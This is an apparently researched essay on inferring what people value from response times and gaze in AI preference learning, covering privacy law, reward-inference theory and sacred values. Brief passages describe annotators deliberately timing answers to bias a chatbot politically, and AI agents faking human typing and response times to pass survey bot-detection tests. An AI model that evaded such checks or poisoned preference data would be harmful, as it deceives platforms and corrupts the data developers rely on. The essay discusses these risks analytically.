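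People who heard that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who heard that it mainly used listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed people's behaviour, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the researchers. Nearly half of the participants reported adjusting their behaviour in similar ways in everyday life. Some kept separate accounts for different moods. Others skipped songs they enjoyed so that the app wouldn't play too many like them, so a skip doesn't always mean that the listener dislikes the song.

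People also change where they look when they know their gaze is being recorded. In *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* (Wong and Stephen, 2019), participants watched videos of people. Those who were led to believe that nobody was recording their eyes looked more at chests and waists than those who knew about the eye-tracker. The effect may wear off, at least for some people. In *Eye contact avoidance in crowds*, some people wearing eye-trackers were very conscious of where they looked, while others unlocked their phones and wrote private messages in full view of the camera.

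Paid annotators have stronger reasons to adapt their behaviour. Those paid per comparison earn more by answering fast, even when their preferences are weak. If the platform rejects fast answers as careless, annotators can wait before clicking, which makes all their preferences look weak.

An annotator with an agenda could do more damage by answering quickly on purpose. In the weighting formula that Echenique and colleagues derived for pooled annotators, an answer given after 0.2 units of decision time counts 25 times as much as one given after 1 unit. Someone who wanted a chatbot to favour a political party could decide in advance to pick that party's side instantly every time. ResponseRank is harder to manipulate because it uses the order of each annotator's own response times, which doesn't change if they speed up every answer. But they could still manipulate it by speeding up only on the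 questions they cared about.

Some annotators may be AI agents, whose response times would reflect their software rather than anyone's preferences. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a survey on seven paid platforms with tests designed to detect AI agents. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. The best single test was based on typing behaviour, including unnaturally fast or regular rhythms.

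Faking human behaviour is possible but currently expensive. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed every test it attempted. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, while a person took 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to earn $1. Faking the response time for a single comparison would be far easier, because an agent would only have to wait before clicking.

### What gaze and timing reveal besides preference

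Gaze can reveal a person's health. According to *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021), anxious people tend to watch for threats, depressed people spend less time looking at pleasant images, and autistic people tend to look less at faces. Changes in pupil size can also indicate sexual attraction if the observer knows what the person is looking at. These are mostly differences between groups, so a company that used them to diagnose individuals would make many mistakes, and a wrong guess about someone's health or sexuality can also do harm.

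Eye movements can identify people too, even without knowing what they were looking at. *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics* (2024) describes someone whose laptop and car both track their eyes. An attacker who matched the two recordings could use the car's GPS to follow the laptop's owner. Removing names from a gaze dataset is therefore not enough to anonymise it.

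Response times reveal less than gaze, but they can expose things that people chose not to say, such as how much they fear losses. Konovalov and Krajbich could partly infer this from how fast people declined a gamble. An insurer or a casino might pay for such information. Hesitation, which helps developers estimate preference strength, would also help salespeople decide when to push. *Privacy Implications of Eye Tracking in Mixed Reality* (2020) warns that advertisers could use gaze to detect when a shopper is unsure, and could show anxious people offers that are about to expire.

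Technical protections can hide some of what gaze data reveals. Steil and Huang (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, added calibrated noise to recordings from 20 people. This prevented identification and hid their gender, but a program could still detect what type of document they were reading. Nobody has shown that preference strength, a much fainter signal, would survive the noise. Blocking access to the eye-tracker may not be enough either. Some virtual-reality headsets draw only the area the user is looking at in full detail, and *EyeSpy* (2026) shows that an attacker can infer gaze from the effect this has on the headset's performance.

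### What consent and the law cover

Someone who agrees to eye-tracking so that a chatbot can improve its answers has probably not agreed to a test for depression. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) cites a definition from the US standards agency NIST that counts using data for a purpose the person didn't authorise as a privacy breach. But users can't easily foresee what a company might infer from their gaze, and new methods may extract more from old recordings.

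The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about health and sexual orientation, and to biometric data used to identify someone. A gaze recording falls into these categories if a company uses it to detect anxiety or recognise the user, but may not if the company uses it only to see which image someone looked at. Consent must also be specific and freely given, and it is doubtful that annotators who would lose their work by refusing can consent freely.

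The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and it lists satisfaction as an emotion. An employer who used webcams to read annotators' satisfaction from their faces would probably break the law. It is less clear whether the ban covers estimating preference strength from response times, because a preference is not obviously an emotion and a response time alone may not be biometric data. In most other settings, the Act allows emotion recognition but requires whoever uses it to inform the people affected.

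The United States has no equivalent national law, and what state laws cover depends largely on how they define the data. California and Colorado extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. California's definition covers measurements of nervous system activity but excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data, so it should cover an error-related potential recorded from the scalp but not the same reaction inferred from a pause or a glance. California separately treats typing rhythms as biometric information if they can identify someone. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law lists scans of the iris, retina and face geometry but doesn't mention gaze. A webcam eye-tracker that maps the user's face could still fall under it, but a clock that times the user's answers would not.

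## Can passive behaviour show what a person values, and not only what they choose?

Passive behaviour can show what a person values only if we assume in advance how the behaviour relates to those values. A fast, confident choice may come from a strong preference, a habit the person regrets, or a moral rule they never weigh against anything. We can learn more about how people decide from their response times and gaze, but without such an assumption we can't tell which parts of the process reflect what they value.

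### What could the person have done instead of pausing?

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every human signal as a choice from a set of things the person could have done. Suppose someone switches off a robot. They could have done nothing, in which case the robot would have finished its planned movement. The robot can therefore infer that the person prefers it to stop where it is. In general, the probability that a person chooses option $c$ is

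$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $\psi(c)$ is the outcome that option $c$ stands for, and $r$ is the reward function. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and if it is 0, they choose at random. If the options are two chatbot answers and $\beta$ is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

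To apply this to a pause, a developer has to decide what the person could have done instead. Suppose an annotator has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers now, and five more seconds of thought would raise this to 80%. Thinking for those five seconds reduces their reward by 1 unit, and picking the better answer gives them $d$ more reward than picking the worse one, so the net gain from thinking is $0.2d - 1$. With $\beta$ at 1, they pause 35% of the time if $d$ is 2 and 73% of the time if $d$ is 10, so a pause is evidence of a large difference between the answers, whereas the drift-diffusion model implies that it is evidence of a small one.

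| What the developer assumes about the pause | What the pause implies |
|---|---|
| The annotator chose to think because the answer mattered | A large difference in reward |
| Evidence accumulated slowly | A small difference in reward |
| The annotator wanted to look thoughtful | Something about who was watching |
| The phone rang | Nothing |

The same five-second response time is consistent with every row of the table. Jeon and colleagues warn that it is easy to get a choice set wrong when nobody observes it, and they acknowledge that their formula won't suit every kind of feedback. It is a poor fit for the second row because people in the drift-diffusion model don't choose how long to take.

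The framework also lets a system combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent once the reward function is known. Suppose a slow answer is three times as likely under a weak preference as under a strong one, and so is looking back and forth often between two images. Multiplying gives odds of nine to one in favour of a weak preference. But these two signals carry some of the same information, as noted earlier, so nine to one is too high.

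### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

In the formula, people make mistakes only at random. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and inferring what they value is much harder for a system that doesn't know which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that, with a suitable planner, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

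Suppose an annotator always picks the safer advice about cooked rice. Here are three explanations:

| What the annotator wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Safe advice | They pick what they want |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed rule that happens to select safe advice |
| Dangerous advice | They always pick the opposite of what they want |

All three predict the same choice in every situation, so observing more choices will never distinguish between them. The proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. This ambiguity can reverse the ranking of outcomes, which makes it worse than not knowing the unit or zero point of someone's reward function, since that leaves the ranking unchanged.

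The obvious reply is that the third explanation is absurd and we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue as follows:

1. Every explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. "They want nothing and follow a fixed rule" is that program plus a few instructions. It is therefore among the simplest explanations.
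3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one.
4. The true explanation is probably longer than the simplest ones, since it must also specify which behaviour counts as a mistake, and by how much.

The last step is a conjecture. The paper supports it with an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the third step is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity, because it implies that a person's values and their exact opposite are almost equally simple.

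Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, since people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree.

### Do response times and gaze get round the theorem?

The theorem is about what people do, while response times and gaze are clues to how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this difference with an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

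If we could see Alice's reasoning, we could tell which aim she had. An eye-tracker might help by showing whether she studied the cards or Bob's face, but a player who wants money also studies faces, to detect a bluff. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that looking inside a decision helps only if its parts mean what they appear to mean.

The theorem still holds if we count response times and eye movements as behaviour, because a planner that ignores the reward function can produce the pauses and glances along with the choices. The reversed explanation also still fits. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the drift-diffusion model and assume that evidence accumulates towards the option a person likes less, the model predicts the same choices and response times. The assumption that drift points towards what people want is therefore normative, even though it looks like a technical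 detail.

The best defence of passive signals is that nobody believes the reversed explanation, so a developer only has to choose between plausible ones. Response times help with that choice. Within the diffusion model, for example, they can distinguish a cautious person from one with strong preferences. The assumption that people make easy choices quickly is modest, and researchers have tested it in experiments where they set the payoffs.

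Response times can help separate preference from random noise, but they cannot separate preference from a bias that pushes someone quickly in the same direction every time. For example, a smoker who wants to quit might still take every cigarette offered, without hesitation. Their choices and response times would both indicate a strong preference for smoking. This may not be a problem if a system only has to predict the smoker's choices, but it is a serious one if the system is supposed to help them.

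### How people read each other's hesitation

People seem to assume that hesitation means a weak preference. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, showed 415 people videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls. Viewers rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale equivalent to 0–50. The average rating fell by about 2.9 points per second, from roughly 36 after 3 seconds to 19 after 9. About one viewer in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

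Viewers could also use response times to predict choices they hadn't seen. If someone chooses A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, the slower choice suggests that C is closer to A in value, and so better than B. On a scale where 50 meant "equally likely", 478 viewers rated the chance that the person would pick C over B at 58 on average. When the person had chosen both B and C over A, viewers rated the chance that they would pick whichever had been chosen faster at about 65. Ratings were higher, at 72 to 75, when the earlier choices alone implied the answer.

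In three further experiments, each with about 480 people, the person choosing was described as cautious in some cases and careless in others. Participants inferred a stronger preference when the person was cautious, as they should if caution means a higher boundary. The model also predicts that speed affects this inference more for cautious people. This effect was just significant in one experiment, marginal in another and absent in the third.

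Gates and colleagues used staged videos, so there was no true preference to compare the ratings with. Their results show how people interpret hesitation, but not whether they are right. The results do suggest that a normative assumption might come from how most people interpret pauses. A system that used this assumption would at least make mistakes that its users could understand. Gates and colleagues caution that the choices they studied had low stakes. In moral situations, people know that others will judge them by how long they take, and may hurry or hesitate to influence that judgement.

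### How much does a wrong model of the person matter?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so a developer needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong et al. (2022) construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also show that, under reasonable assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want.

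When a preference is strong, a small error in modelling choices can cause a large error in its inferred strength. Suppose an annotator presses the wrong key 1% of the time and the developer's model doesn't allow for this. If the annotator's true Bradley–Terry strength is 8, they choose the better answer about 99% of the time, and the developer infers a strength of 4.6. A true strength of 20 also looks like 4.6. The inferred strength can be wrong by any amount, even though the predicted choice probability is never off by more than one percentage point.

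Systematic mistakes distort inferred preferences most when the system treats them as random. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems given the correct model of a person's irrationality with systems that assumed only random error. The wrong assumption reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a simulated person sees only a few steps ahead and walks to a poor reward nearby because a better one is out of sight. A system that assumes random error infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

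A system can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they can't properly judge a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers that the person gave the worst possible feedback for their true reward function, and learns the opposite of what they want. Some of these errors are much less harmful than others, so a designer who isn't sure can try to err in the safer direction.

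Gaze could be especially useful for working out which options a person considered. If the shopper never looked at the cheaper product, the robot can leave it out of the choice set and draw no conclusion about the shopper's taste in packaging. The same could apply to an annotator who never read the second answer. But an annotator who stopped reading that answer because it opened badly did consider it and rejected it. Gaze shows which words a person didn't read, but a developer still has to work out why the person didn't read them.

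### When people refuse to weigh one thing against another

So far, "reward" has meant anything that a person trades off against other things. Many people say they hold some values that they would never trade. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. Psychologists distinguish three kinds of choice:

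- A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as salary against travelling time.
- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money.
- A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) gave students in Zurich examples of all three kinds of trade-off. In one taboo trade-off, the president of a village council had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. In one tragic trade-off, a chief executive could afford to improve either safety at work or environmental protection. The table shows how difficult the students found the choices, on a scale from 1 to 7.

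| Kind of trade-off | First experiment (83 students) | Second experiment (130 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Routine | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Tragic | 5.3 | 4.6 |

Students found the taboo trade-offs easier than the routine ones, even though the taboo ones involved more serious matters. In the first experiment, they also found the taboo trade-offs slightly more distressing, so they didn't find them easier out of indifference.

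The drift-diffusion model can account for this pattern, but only because drift depends on the *difference* between two options and not on the importance of either. With invented values:

| Choice | Value of each option | Difference | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood protection or a prettier square | 20 and 2 | 18 | Very fast |
| Safety at work or the environment | 20 and 19 | 1 | Slow |
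| One newspaper or another | 2 and 1 | 1 | Slow |

A system that only had response times would treat the chief executive's dilemma like the choice of newspaper. If it concluded that the executive hardly cared, it might settle the matter at random. Real response times depend somewhat on how good both options are and how much is at stake, but these effects can work in opposite directions. A more reliable way to measure importance is to compare each option with something trivial. If someone quickly chooses both safety and the environment over the village square, both probably matter to them.

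Hanselmann and Tanner measured reported difficulty, and suggest reaction times as a measure for later work. The times that other researchers have recorded mostly fit the pattern, though none of them comes from a direct comparison of the three kinds of trade-off:

- In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They took 4.7 seconds on average for sacred values and 5.5 for others. But the ratings for sacred values were close to the top of the scale, and people generally give extreme answers faster. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* also cautions against applying results from such ideologically extreme groups to other people.
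- In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, people judged the same actions either morally or by how practical or pleasant they were. Moral judgments were faster, but only by 4% (3.66 seconds against 3.82).
- In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, people took 4.3 seconds to decide about scenarios involving intentional harm by personal force, and 6.2 seconds about scenarios without it. The scenarios differed in other ways too, which may have affected the times.

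### A strong preference or a rule?

A fast refusal could mean that a person weighed the options and found one far better, or that they applied a rule without weighing anything. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered people real money to give up personal values while scanning their brains. Values that people refused to sell were associated with more activity in regions that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules. The researchers take this as a sign that sacred values work through rules rather than costs and benefits. The evidence is indirect, because a brain region can be active for more than one reason.

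If people do follow rules, the estimators in earlier sections are measuring something that doesn't exist. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* notes that no amount of another good can compensate for the loss of a protected one. There is then no point of indifference between the two goods, and Konovalov and Krajbich were looking for such a point when they averaged people's slowest answers.

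Response times could help detect such a rule, though. Suppose a researcher offers someone $10 for their vote, then $1,000, then $100,000. Someone willing to sell at some price should refuse more slowly as the offers approach that price, and accept faster once they are well above it. Someone who follows a rule should refuse equally fast every time. But a person whose price is $10 million would also refuse all three offers quickly.

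Another problem is that people have a social reason to refuse taboo trade-offs quickly. Tetlock and colleagues predict that the longer someone appears to consider such a trade-off, the more outrage they provoke, even if they eventually refuse. According to *The Effects of Decision Time on Perceptions of Decisions and Decision Makers*, earlier research has confirmed that people judge these choices by how long they take as well as by their outcome. In tragic trade-offs, by contrast, observers disapprove of someone who finds the choice easy. A person who knows that others are watching may therefore refuse a bribe instantly while privately tempted, or agonise in public over a dilemma they have already settled. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that people's choices may contradict what their community declares sacred.

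Researchers can build these refusals into models of choice. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) designed such a model in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* and tested it on health decisions that trade lives against money. But the modeller has to know which trades are taboo, and this varies between people, so a dataset that pools different groups may have no single set of sacred values. For example, Tetlock and colleagues expected free-market libertarians to accept the sale of votes or body organs, and Marxists to object even to many ordinary sales.

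Some evidence suggests that hurried choices can broadly reflect the values people report. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* had people choose quickly between morally charged items. Their choices were related to their answers on a standard questionnaire about moral values, even when they were drunk or doing a second task at the same time.

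### Wanting something, preferring it on reflection, and being better off

Even a perfect measure of preference strength would leave open which preferences a system should serve. Consider someone who reads alarming news on their phone until one in the morning:

| | In this example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary wanting | They want to see the next story | Clicks, gaze and fast choices |
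| Considered preference | They would rather have stopped at eleven | Asking them the next day, or limits they set in advance |
| Well-being | They sleep badly and feel worse | Their sleep, health and mood over time |

Passive signals are closest to the first row, because the system records them while the person wants something. They may also reflect considered preferences when those match what the person wants in the moment, as they usually would in a choice between snacks. The two often differed in the engagement data discussed earlier. Considered preferences can also differ from well-being. For example, someone may decide after careful thought to eat rice left on the counter for two days because they wrongly believe it is safe.

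Considered preferences are also less stable than they appear in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another experiment, researchers argued for one answer to a problem about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational. A developer who asks people what they want on reflection has to decide how much they should reflect and which arguments they should hear first.

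The distinction between what people value and what they choose matters most when a system can change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an advertising system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes, because they buy the product, that they like it. The purchases are equally consistent with buyers wanting the product when they see the advert and with the advert making them act against wants that haven't changed. Response times wouldn't separate these explanations, since an effective advert could also make people buy faster. The system needs a rule about which choices count, such as those people made before they saw the advert or those they stand by once they know how the advert works.
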